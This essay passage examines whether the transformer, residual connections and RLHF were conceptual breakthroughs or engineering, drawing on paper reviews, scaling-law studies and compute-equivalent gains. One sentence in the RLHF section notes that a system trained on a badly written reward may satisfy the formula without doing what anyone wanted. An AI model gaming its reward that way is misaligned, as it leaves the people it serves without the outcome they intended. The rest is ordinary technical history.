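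A footnote in "Attention Is All You Need" bears on whether the transformer could have been planned, because it records who did what. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention and started the effort to evaluate the idea. Noam Shazeer proposed the scaling and the multiple heads. Niki Parmar designed and tested "countless model variants". Once Uszkoreit had made his proposal, the team had a goal, a named method and a test, which is close to the definition of engineering. The team still had to search for details that worked. Reviewer 1 found that the schedule for changing the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) seemed to matter a lot, and that a simpler procedure that works well for LSTMs appeared to fail.

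The transformer's *effect* was plainly large. It is harder to say whether *more inputs* to the older methods would have done as well. By the paper's estimates, an ensemble of ConvS2S networks took about 23 times as much compute to train as the smaller transformer, yet scored about one BLEU point lower. But an ensemble is only one way to use more compute, and these figures do not show what an LSTM could have done if the compute had been allocated to suit it.

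### Residual connections

By 2015 researchers knew that adding layers to a network made it better at recognising images, but that beyond some depth it did worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained ordinary ("plain") networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a collection with 1.28 million training images in a thousand categories. The deeper network's first guess was wrong on 28.54% of the validation images, compared with 27.94% for the shallower one.

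The deeper network did worse on its training examples as well as on new ones, so the problem was not just that it had memorised the training examples, as a network that is too large may do. This should not happen, because adding 16 layers that pass their input along unchanged to the trained 18-layer network would produce a 34-layer network that does exactly as well. A solution at least as good therefore exists, but the training procedure was failing to find it "in feasible time". He and colleagues named this the degradation problem.

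Their fix was to make it easy for a layer to do nothing. Suppose that the ideal output of a small stack of layers is $H(x)$ when the input is $x$. In a plain network the layers have to produce $H(x)$ from scratch. He and colleagues had them learn only the difference from the input, $F(x)=H(x)-x$, and added the input back at the end:

$$y = F(x) + x$$

If these layers should ideally leave $x$ unchanged, training only has to push $F$ toward zero, which should be easier than getting several nonlinear layers to reproduce their input. The added $x$ travels along a shortcut that skips the layers and needs no extra parameters. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error dropped from 28.54% to 25.03%, and it now beat its 18-layer counterpart (27.88%).

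A second paper gave a clearer account of why this works. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, considered a chain of such units in which nothing interferes with the shortcut. The output of any deep unit $L$ is then the output of any earlier unit $l$ plus everything that the units between them have added:

$$x_L = x_l + \sum_{i=l}^{L-1} F(x_i)$$

Training sends an error signal backwards through the network to tell each layer how to change. From the equation above, the signal that reaches unit $l$ is

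$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_l}=\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_L}\left(1+\frac{\partial}{\partial x_l}\sum_{i=l}^{L-1}F(x_i)\right)$$

where $E$ is the error. The 1 in the brackets means that part of the signal always gets through whole, whatever the layers in between do to the rest. If each shortcut instead multiplied its input by one half, a network with 54 units would shrink that part by a factor of $2^{54}$, or about 18 quadrillion.

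### Who deserves the credit for residual connections

In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues listed several forerunners of residual connections, including early networks with an extra layer running straight from input to output. They also cited highway networks, which they described as "concurrent" with their own work. Highway networks are the main reason people still dispute the credit.

Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, had published in May, seven months earlier. They too had found that plain networks become harder to train with depth, and their cure also let information skip layers. They borrowed it from the LSTM, whose gates let a network carry information across many time steps, and used it to carry information across many layers. Their general formula was

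$$y = H(x)\cdot T(x) + x\cdot C(x)$$

where $H(x)$ is the ordinary output of the layer, the transform gate $T$ sets how much of it to use, and the carry gate $C$ sets how much of the input to keep. On a task of recognising handwritten digits, plain networks trained much worse as their depth rose from 10 layers to 100, while highway networks seemed not to suffer at all. The team had also started training one with 900 layers, and it had shown no signs of difficulty so far.

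Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Who invented deep residual learning?* (2025) notes that the most cited scientific article of the century is about residual connections, and gives a timeline of how they evolved. According to *Five Months in Munich*, akmaier's commentary on Schmidhuber's priority claims, Schmidhuber's student Sepp Hochreiter submitted a thesis on 15 June 1991 that proposed residual connections with a weight of 1.0 to preserve the training signal.

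The case for the highway network's priority can be made in one line of algebra. If both gates in the highway formula are set to 1, it becomes $y=H(x)+x$, which is a residual connection. The encyclopedia article *Residual neural network* accordingly calls the residual network equivalent to a highway network with open gates. But this works only for the general formula. In the networks they trained, Srivastava and colleagues set $C=1-T$ for simplicity, so opening one gate closes the other and no gate setting gives $H(x)+x$.

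Kaiming He and colleagues had made a similar argument in 2015, pointing out that their shortcuts have no gates and always pass everything through. They also said highway networks had not shown gains in accuracy at extreme depth. That seems right, at least for the May paper on highway networks. The deepest network in its table of test accuracy had 32 layers and scored 90.34%, while a 19-layer one scored 92.24%. However, the deeper network had about half the parameters and was trained on fewer images.

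"Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks" (2016) compared plain shortcuts with highway-style gates in a 110-layer residual network. With the best starting value found for the gates, the error on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, was 8.70%, against 6.61% with plain shortcuts. With several other starting values, the gated network failed to train properly. Putting a gate on the shortcut alone, and starting it almost fully open, gave an error of 6.91%. In principle, this last network could have learned to imitate plain shortcuts, so its higher error came from difficulty in training rather than a limit on what it could represent.

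The experiment favours He and colleagues, but they ran it themselves, on a network they had designed for their own kind of shortcut. The 6.91% result supports their view that an open path is what matters, but it also shows how little separates their design from a well-adjusted relative of the older one. The fairest division of credit probably gives the additive path, and the first demonstration that it makes very deep networks trainable, to the line of work from Hochreiter to the highway networks. He and colleagues showed that the path works best with nothing on it and that the extra depth improves accuracy. As with Newton and his forerunners, each side can describe "the idea" at the level of detail that suits it. The survey *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) says that the LSTM already had an additive flow of information, but that residual networks still marked a "fundamental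 shift" in how people design deep networks.

Residual connections were recognised quickly, whoever deserves the credit for them. When He and colleagues posted their paper in December 2015, a group of their networks, up to 152 layers deep, had already won that year's ImageNet classification contest. The right label was missing from the group's top five guesses for 3.57% of the test images. Their submissions also took first place in ImageNet detection and localisation, and in detection and segmentation on COCO, another image dataset. A year and a half later, Vaswani and colleagues put a residual connection around every sub-layer of the transformer and explained it in only a sentence or two.

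Contest victories measure *effect*, and residual connections look rather ordinary on most of the other criteria. The two sides dispute their *novelty*. It is hard to name an *assumption* that the field had to give up, since researchers already believed that deeper networks could perform better, and residual connections let them keep that belief. In Kuhn's terms, the degradation problem was an anomaly that He and colleagues resolved within the existing paradigm, much as Clairaut reconciled the moon's motion with Newton's laws in 1750 without changing the laws.

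On *planning*, the argument about copying the shallower network nearly gives the solution. But in 2015 He and colleagues did not know why the plain networks trained badly, and left that to future work. Still, two groups found similar solutions within seven months of each other, which suggests that people working on the problem were in a position to find one.

Residual connections meet the fifth criterion, the one that matters most to forecasters, more clearly than the transformer does. This is surprising, because they add only one term to an equation and may not have been new. But giving the older method more inputs, in the form of more layers, made it worse. On the budgets of the time, stacking plain layers would probably never have produced a useful 152-layer network.

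### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning improves a system's behaviour by rewarding it, which requires someone to write down what earns a reward. In a video game the score will do. It is much harder to write a formula for a well-scrambled egg, and a system that trains on a bad formula may satisfy the formula without doing what anyone wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had a second network learn the reward from people's choices. Three processes run at the same time:

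1. The system acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to collect as much *predicted* reward as possible.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better.
3. The second network, the reward model, adjusts its predictions to agree with the person's choices so far.

The link between rewards and choices is an old formula, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards that the model predicts for two clips, the probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

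$$P(1 \succ 2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

If two clips have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50%, and if their rewards are 2 and 1, it is 73%. Chess ratings similarly convert a gap in points into a probability of winning. Training penalises the reward model by $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability it gave to the person's choice, so a confident wrong prediction brings a large penalty. The team also assumed that one answer in ten is random, since people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

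The method was practical because it needed little human time. Contractors spent between half an hour and five hours on each task. They judged less than 1% of what the system did, or about 0.1% according to Christiano and colleagues' conference abstract. With about an hour of feedback, the team could teach behaviours such as a backflip, for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand.

Christiano and colleagues did not present the basic approach as new. They wrote that others had considered it before, and they followed two earlier papers by Akrour and others in particular. Those papers had dealt with small problems, with four degrees of freedom or a few discrete states, and with rewards built from hand-made features. Christiano and colleagues worked with dozens of degrees of freedom and with Atari games, using deep networks for both the behaviour and the reward. They named scaling human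 feedback up to deep reinforcement learning as their "key contribution". (One of the team was Dario Amodei, who dates his "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis to the same year.)

NIPS published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* in 2017, although two reviewers doubted its novelty. Reviewer 3 found the contributions "rather incremental" and hesitated mainly because the method was too close to previous work. Reviewer 2 described it as "a trivially [sic] extension" of existing techniques. Only Reviewer 1 was enthusiastic, calling the problem important and predicting that the paper would get "a lot of attention from the community".

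So the common claim has one clear example, though even here one of the three reviewers saw the paper's promise. Reviewers 2 and 3 correctly said that the method was an existing one applied to harder problems, as Christiano and colleagues had said themselves. If the two reviewers misjudged anything, it was how much applying the method to harder problems could matter.

### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

Language came later. Other researchers adapted the method to continuing text in a given style and to summarising. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then used it on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next token of text from the internet, which is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They trained the new models, InstructGPT, in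 three steps:

1. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 trained on these.
2. The contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning pushed the language model toward answers that the reward model scored highly.

These steps took about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts, which is tiny next to the text that GPT-3 had learned from.

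The contractors then judged the models' outputs on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, give or take 3 points. That figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples.

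These comparisons mix the effects of two kinds of training, because InstructGPT learned from the written examples as well as the rankings. But Ouyang and colleagues also compared it with a GPT-3 trained only on the examples. The contractors preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time, so a good deal of the improvement came from the rankings.

The human evaluations of InstructGPT measured which outputs people preferred, not what the models could do. The judges came from the same team of contractors whose rankings were used to train the models, but a separate group that took no part in the training preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, but it showed no significant improvement on tests of bias. GPT-3 could also do some of the same things, such as answering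 questions about computer code, if the user wrote the prompt carefully, so part of the training's effect was to make GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use.

Ouyang and colleagues call their work "a direct application of RLHF" to language models, and they followed the procedure of the earlier summarising work. Judged by novelty and planning, it is about as close to pure engineering as an important advance gets. The paper comes closest to breaking an assumption in its opening claim that making language models bigger does not inherently make them better at following a user's intent. Anyone who expected scale alone to produce a good assistant had to abandon that view, but it is not clear how many researchers held it.

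OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had also trained with human feedback, at the end of November 2022. Two months later LeCun, then at Meta, told a group of reporters and executives that "in terms of underlying techniques, ChatGPT is not particularly innovative" (NYU Tandon, *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*). He also called it "well put together". AI researchers generally agreed with him, according to Carpenter (2023), *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative.'* The day ZDNet's story about his remarks appeared, news broke that Microsoft would reportedly invest another $10 billion in OpenAI.

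LeCun had a stake in the matter, since Meta had recently withdrawn its own science model, Galactica, after three days of public trial. But his statement was about techniques, and it was correct. The transformer and Christiano and colleagues' method were both more than five years old. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls ChatGPT "not particularly innovative"* also reports his explanation that ChatGPT might by then be better than Galactica because OpenAI had spent two months collecting feedback from millions of users and paying people to label it.

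That explanation bears on the fifth criterion. According to LeCun, any gap between the two products came from a known method and a large supply of feedback, which another company could presumably have collected too. Ouyang and colleagues found that a model without the feedback did not match one a hundred times smaller that had it. Both can be true, because LeCun is describing the effect of more labelled judgements, while the larger model had only more parameters. Whether more inputs alone could have done what RLHF did therefore depends on whether labelled judgements count as an input.

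| Criterion | Transformer | Residual connections | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| New idea | The parts were old; a translation model with attention alone was new | Disputed; the additive path was old, the ungated version in very deep networks newer | No, by its developers' own account |
| Broken assumption | Yes for translation researchers, though convolutional models had weakened it | Hardly | Hardly |
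| No plan | Goal and test known; the details took much searching | Goal known, cause of the problem unknown; two groups got there within months | Largely planned, above all in 2022 |
| Large effect | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly after 2022 |
| Inputs not enough | Probably, on 2017 budgets | Yes; more plain layers made things worse | Yes for more parameters, no for more feedback |

### How much of the common claim holds

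Only the row for effect is the same in every column, so "proved decisive" is the safer part of the claim. Bela reports in the South China Morning Post that the residual-network paper came first in the journal Nature's analysis of the century's most cited papers. According to Slashdot's *The Most-Cited Papers of the Twenty-First Century*, it has between 103,756 and 254,074 citations, depending on the database, and the transformer paper is also in the top ten.

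The same list shows that a decisive contribution need not be a conceptual one. It consists mostly of papers on methods and software, and it doesn't include mRNA vaccines, the gene-editing tool CRISPR or the detection of gravitational waves. People cite a method when they use it, so a high citation count shows that many researchers found it useful.

There is less support for calling these papers decisive in the sense that progress would have stopped without them. Researchers could already train highway networks with a hundred layers, and ConvS2S already worked in parallel and translated about as well as competing recurrent systems. Somebody would probably have found a workable substitute for either advance, although perhaps a worse one and perhaps some years later.

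RLHF looked incremental to two of its three reviewers. The transformer looked incremental only in its components, and Reviewer 1, who made that point, still expected it to have a large and immediate effect. Residual connections had already won five first places in competitions by the time the paper came out, though a sceptic who knew the highway paper could reasonably have thought the step was small. The three cases are also a biased sample, because people remember them for their success and forget the papers that looked incremental and were.

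People mainly failed to foresee where the advances would lead. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues wrote about robots and Atari games, but their method became best known for its use in chatbots. The transformer's reviewers judged its translation results soundly, but they had no evidence about whether the same design would keep improving with scale on almost any kind of text. For someone in 2017 forecasting when AGI would arrive, that mattered much more than the transformer's excellence at translation.

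## Measuring an advance by the compute it saves

Researchers have since measured how the transformer improves with scale, using a unit called the compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times more compute the older method would need to match the new one. It is the most exact attempt so far to quantify the line between engineering and conceptual breakthrough, and it measures breakthrough in the fifth sense, in which more inputs would not have been enough.

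Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it in four steps:

1. Train a model the old way with an amount of compute $C$ and measure how well it does.
2. Do the same with the improvement added.
3. Estimate how much compute, $C'$, the old way would need to reach the improved score.
4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

Davidson and colleagues wanted to compare techniques that developers apply after a model's main training, but these techniques raise scores on tests with quite different units. They therefore measured each gain by how much more training compute a model would need to do as well without the technique. If it would need five times as much, the gain is 5. They ran no experiments of their own, so they could often give only a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a small language model that its developers taught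 to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain there is more than 20. The tools did not improve Toolformer's translation, so the gain there is 1.

If we measure an improvement by a single number, we also assume that it helps a small laboratory as much as a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replace the number with a function, $f(C)$. A new method with compute $C/f(C)$ performs as well as the old method with compute $C$. If $f$ is 2 for every $C$, the new method always needs half as much compute. If $f$ grows with $C$, the method saves a larger share of compute for laboratories that use more of it, and Gundlach and colleagues call it scale-dependent.

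### Constant gains and growing gains

The difference comes from the shape of the scaling curves. A language model's loss, its average prediction error, falls with training compute roughly as

$$L(C) = L_0 + kC^{-a}$$

where $L_0$ is a floor that no model can get below, because text is never perfectly predictable. The exponent $a$ sets how quickly the rest of the error shrinks. Suppose the old method has constants $k$ and $a$, and the new one has $k'$ and $a'$. Setting the two losses equal and solving for $f$ gives

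$$f(C)=\left(\frac{k}{k'}\right)^{1/a'} C^{\,1-a/a'}$$

If the exponents are equal, the power of $C$ is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with scale for as long as the curves hold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes the same contrast in terms of a plot of capability against compute, where an ordinary improvement shifts the line to the left and a scale-dependent one makes it steeper.

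Gundlach and colleagues measured a scaling exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer. Because of this small difference, the transformer's compute advantage grows as the LSTM's compute raised to the power $1-0.067/0.093$, or about 0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

### Taking apart a 22,000-fold gain

Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain an earlier estimate of algorithmic progress by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected results for more than 200 language models and fitted a scaling law in which methods improve steadily over time. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023, that rate compounds to a roughly 22,000-fold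 gain in efficiency, while the compute developers used grew about a millionfold over the same period. (Gundlach and colleagues date the 22,000 figure to 2012–2023.)

Ho and colleagues warned that their data did not directly show even a 10,000-fold gain, and that some improvements probably matter only at certain scales. Their model also assumed that everyone had equally good methods at any given date. Ho later wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that correcting for this might make the growth rate as much as nine times lower, and he called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

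Gundlach and colleagues began with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes had small effects. A newer way of marking word order cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a better arrangement of normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range, cut it by a factor of 1.87. Changing the learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

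Four changes separate a 2017-style transformer from a modern one. Their individual gains multiply to 3.55, but making all four at once gave a gain of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would do worse than it did in a Model T. Someone who tested parts this way would overestimate what each newer part contributed. With the switch from the LSTM included, the measured total was 7.9. Adding generous estimates from other papers for improvements that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested brought it to about 76, still far short of 22,000.

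The researchers trained transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million on text from the web, adjusting the learning rate separately for each kind of network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to bring the loss to within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to bring it to within 2.5.

The gap widened because the transformer's curve has a larger exponent. Going from 3.4 to 2.5 cuts the excess error by a factor of 1.36. That takes about 98 times as much compute on the LSTM's curve ($1.36^{1/0.067}$) and about 27 times as much on the transformer's ($1.36^{1/0.093}$). The gap therefore grows by a factor of $98/27$, or about 3.6, and 7.9 times 3.6 is close to 29.

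Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOPs (arithmetic operations), which they take as the compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale the total gain over the LSTM is 3,360, made up of three factors:

- 352 from replacing the LSTM with a transformer
- 3.7 from the "Chinchilla" rebalancing, a change in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training text
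- 2.6 from everything else, mainly a design called mixture of experts (a factor of 2, taken from other papers) and the component changes

Because gains multiply, their logarithms add, and so one can express each factor as a share of the total:

$$\frac{\log_{10}352+\log_{10}3.7}{\log_{10}3360}=\frac{2.55+0.57}{3.53}\approx 0.88$$

By this count the transformer and the rebalancing account for 88% of the gain, and the transformer alone for 72%. The remaining 12% still reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2.6, which is a worthwhile saving for any developer. These percentages are based on the reconstructed 3,360-fold gain. Ho and colleagues' figure is 6.5 times larger.

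If this is right, what looked like a steady flow of new methods was largely one method giving larger gains each year as budgets grew. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), from the research organisation Forethought, explains that someone who keeps comparing new models with the LSTM sees the gain rise and concludes that researchers must be finding further improvements, when they are only running the transformer at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at $10^{16}$ FLOPs, a decade of better methods may have improved compute efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, gives over ten years.

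This makes it hard to divide the credit. At 2017 compute levels, the transformer's gain over the LSTM was a factor of about 77. By 2023, the gain was about 1,300 (352 times 3.7) for a 2017-style transformer with the right balance of parameters and data. Most of the increase came from more compute, which is engineering by any definition, but the same compute would have achieved much less without the transformer.

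### What the estimate rests on

The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. An earlier version of the paper extrapolated to $10^{23}$ FLOPs, and Epoch AI described its method as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The current version stops at about $10^{22}$ FLOPs, which is still far beyond its data.

Small errors in the exponents can change the total greatly over such a distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss at $10^{16}$ FLOPs to its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. A cruder way of making the change gave totals from 17 to 2.16 million. The transformer and the rebalancing still supplied most of the gain in all these cases, so their share is much better supported than the total.

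The share also depends on what else the total includes. Gundlach and colleagues left out better training data, which they put at up to 3-fold, and better ways of splitting text into tokens, at 1.68-fold, because they considered both estimates too uncertain. Including both at full value would raise the total to about 17,000-fold and lower the share from 88% to about 74%.

Data may matter more than that. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a representative model recipe and public body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of them. At $10^{19}$ FLOPs, better data was worth a factor of 12.0 and better recipes a factor of 3.7. They scored the models on ten fairly easy question-and-answer tests, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on a fixed body of text, so the two sets of figures are hard to combine. Patel and Han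 also suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, since larger ones can tolerate a good deal of poor text.

The comparison also includes only one LSTM, a plain single-layer design. Gundlach and colleagues found that two layers did worse, but they excluded later variants, and they found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs, whereas transformers have had years of such work. Untried settings might give the LSTM a steeper curve and shrink the transformer's gain. Similarly, researchers long thought plain gradient descent was inherently worse for training transformers than a refinement called Adam, until somebody found settings that nearly closed the gap.

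The experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, which probably also favours the LSTM. Ho and colleagues point out that transformers may show a larger advantage on texts of more than a thousand tokens.

### Whether a growing gain could define a breakthrough

One could define a conceptual breakthrough as an advance whose gain grows with compute, and engineering as an advance whose gain stays constant. This definition avoids words like "big" and "fundamental". People who expect AGI in three years and people who expect it in thirty could run the same experiment and measure the same slope of gain against compute. The definition also classes the transformer as a breakthrough and most of the small component changes as engineering, as most people would want. Gundlach and colleagues come close to proposing it when they suggest that future progress may depend more on new architectures than on refinements.

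The first difficult case is the Chinchilla rebalancing. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues worked out how a developer should divide a given amount of compute, $C$, between a bigger model and more training data. They concluded that most of any increase should go into a bigger model, with the number of parameters growing as $C^{0.73}$ and the number of training tokens only as $C^{0.27}$. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that the two should grow at about the same rate. Later work traced the error to the small models in the 2020 study and to some details of how its researchers had counted parameters and run the training.

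GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two tokens per parameter. The later rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule, the same compute could have trained a model of roughly 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

Gundlach and colleagues took Hoffmann's curves as correct and calculated what it costs to follow Kaplan's rule instead:

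$$M(C)\approx\frac{C}{5.4\times10^{19}}\,(e_N+e_D)^{6.5}$$

Here $e_N$ is the excess error from having too few parameters and $e_D$ the excess error from having too little data. As compute grows, $e_N$ shrinks roughly as $C^{-0.25}$ and $e_D$ only as $C^{-0.08}$, so the shortage of data accounts for a growing share of the excess error. With the constants that Gundlach and colleagues use, the gain is almost exactly 1 at $10^{19}$ FLOPs, 1.2 at $10^{20}$, 3.7 at $1.3\times10^{22}$ and about 7 at $10^{23}$.

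That gain grows, so the rebalancing would count as a conceptual breakthrough. But the network, the training objective and the procedure for adjusting parameters all stayed the same. Researchers had fitted a curve to models that were too small, and others later refitted it more carefully. The gain grows only because the original mistake wastes more and more compute. A company that had used the right balance from the start would have gained nothing from the change, so by this definition it would have had one fewer breakthrough, even though it had missed nothing.

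The definition therefore compares two methods, and the size of an advance depends on which method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of transformers that use mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many sub-networks. If developers train each model in the series with more compute than the last, the gain over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, while the gain over an ordinary transformer stays at 2. Forecasters could correctly calculate either rapid progress or none from these models, depending on the baseline they chose.

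Specifying the older method would fix this, much as specifying a community fixed Kuhn's notion of a revolution. Researchers would still have to agree on whether the gain grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixture of experts as a constant factor of 2. Forethought cites two other studies in which the gain does grow with compute, one estimating a factor of 7 at $10^{22}$ FLOPs and the other a factor of 20 at $10^{20}$. Whether mixture of experts counts as engineering or a breakthrough under the proposed definition therefore depends on which paper one trusts.

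The 2017-style transformer poses the same problem on a smaller scale. Its exponent was 0.089, and the modern transformer's is 0.093. Gundlach and colleagues reasonably call these nearly identical and classify the changes between the two as scale-independent. But the difference is larger than the error they report for the fits, and over five further tenfold increases in compute the gain would grow by a factor of about 1.6. Almost no two exponents will be exactly equal, so the definition needs a threshold that can't be determined from the curves.

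RLHF is a worse fit, because nobody uses it to lower pretraining loss, and it does not register on Gundlach and colleagues' measure. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the fine-tuning that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT produced a gain of more than 3,900 for following instructions, more than 130 on some other language tests, and nothing on many more. The fine-tuning used about 0.3% of the original training compute. Its gain on following instructions, the test that suits it best, is larger than the reconstructed gain from a decade of better pretraining, even though its own developers described the method as a direct application of earlier work.

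Nobody has measured whether that gain grows with compute. Forethought thinks the newer reinforcement learning behind reasoning models is rather likely to depend strongly on scale, partly because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reward success, but it says the evidence is inconclusive. Epoch AI suggests that RLHF would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. That is hard to reconcile with the InstructGPT results, in which people preferred a model slightly smaller than the largest GPT-2 to the full GPT-3.

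Some advances have no measurable gain because the older method cannot match the new one's performance with any amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues note that $f$ is undefined when a method's performance levels off in this way. Residual connections come close to this case, at least if the extra compute goes into adding layers to a network without them. Davidson and colleagues met the same difficulty with programs that let a language model play Minecraft or run chemistry experiments, which the model cannot do alone. Patel and Han add that many model improvements since 2019 were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of compute usable, by keeping training stable and within memory limits. A ratio of FLOPs leaves out much of that value.

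### A trillion times more compute

One can also fix the amount of extra compute in advance and ask what could be built with it using the old ideas. The best-known version is Daniel Kokotajlo's thought experiment in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), in which a "Compute Fairy" visits in 2016 and makes computers twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillion times, faster. OpenAI can then train a model with $10^{35}$ FLOPs instead of GPT-3, which took about $10^{23}$. Kokotajlo asks how likely it is that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive by the end of 2020 with only the ideas of the time.

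He describes five projects that people might try:

- a game-playing network the size of a human brain, trained on thousands of games and the internet
- a vastly larger GPT, with many copies working together as a bureaucracy
- a simulated planet on which intelligence evolves
- automated engineering, in which programs generate and test huge numbers of designs in detailed simulations
- a simulated brain, built from a scan and adjusted until it behaves intelligently

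His answer was 90%, and he said it would have been 99% if he had not allowed for other people's doubts. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whose model he was using, had in effect answered 50%. He estimated that even an answer of 80% would move the median date in her model from about 2050 to about 2040.

A reviewer objected that the exercise matters only if that much compute will soon exist. Kokotajlo replied, in a comment on *Review of Fun with 12 OOMs of Compute*, that he does not assume it will. The first step in Cotra's method is to estimate how much compute AGI-like systems would take with today's knowledge. When anyone could afford that much is a separate step.

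He states a compute budget, which is useful for drawing the line between engineering and breakthrough. He grants that *some* amount of compute would certainly be enough, since one could search through network designs until one worked. He says people disagree about whether a "large but not too large" amount would be enough, and he proposes $10^{35}$ FLOPs as the limit.

The same test works on past advances, and the result depends largely on the compute budget. In 2017 a laboratory that stayed with LSTMs would have needed about 77 times the compute to keep up, so a hundredfold budget could have replaced the transformer but a tenfold one could not. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate a 77-fold increase takes about three years. By 2023 the laboratory would have needed over a thousand times the compute, and a hundredfold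 budget would no longer have been enough. With the fairy's trillionfold budget, nothing in the history of pretraining would count as a breakthrough, since even Ho and colleagues' factor of 22,000 is about 45 million times smaller.

These calculations assume that the LSTM's curve keeps falling at the same rate. Kokotajlo's projections depend on a similar assumption about the networks of 2020, and he admits that his five projects have been tested only in his imagination. He calls the argument "a lot more subjective and hand-wavy" than a technical criticism of Cotra's model would be.

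Kokotajlo includes the simulated planet for people who think that today's networks lack some special ingredient, which enough compute might find by brute-force search. (Cotra estimated that re-running evolution would take $10^{41}$ FLOPs, a million times Kokotajlo's budget, but he lists shortcuts that might close the gap.) If the search worked, it would show that compute can replace researchers. But the ingredient would still be a new idea, so a test of whether old ideas are enough would have to leave this project out.

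### Ideas that suit the chips

All these comparisons measure the number of arithmetic operations but not how quickly a machine can do them. Two models with the same FLOP count can take very different amounts of time and money. The transformer makes better use of parallel chips than the LSTM, so its advantage in dollars or days would probably be more than 77-fold.

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) named this kind of advantage. A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. She argues that such lotteries have delayed progress by making good ideas look like failures. She expects the problem to get worse as manufacturers build chips for particular kinds of calculation, which makes it more expensive to pursue ideas that need other kinds.

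This objection applies less to the measured exponents than to a comparison of prices or training times. The number of operations an LSTM needs to reach a given loss does not depend on the chip, so the lottery can't directly explain the LSTM's shallower curve. It may explain it indirectly. Researchers use, and therefore tune, the methods that run well on their machines, so the lottery could be why the LSTM missed years of tuning.

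For forecasts, the lottery means that the same idea can fail on one generation of chips and be a breakthrough on the next. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that companies are now designing hardware around transformers and may neglect rivals such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several passes instead of writing it token by token. If somebody built a chip that suited text diffusion and it overtook the transformer, the press would very likely report a conceptual breakthrough, although the idea is already known and only the chip would be new.

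## Whether an advance can be classified before it is made

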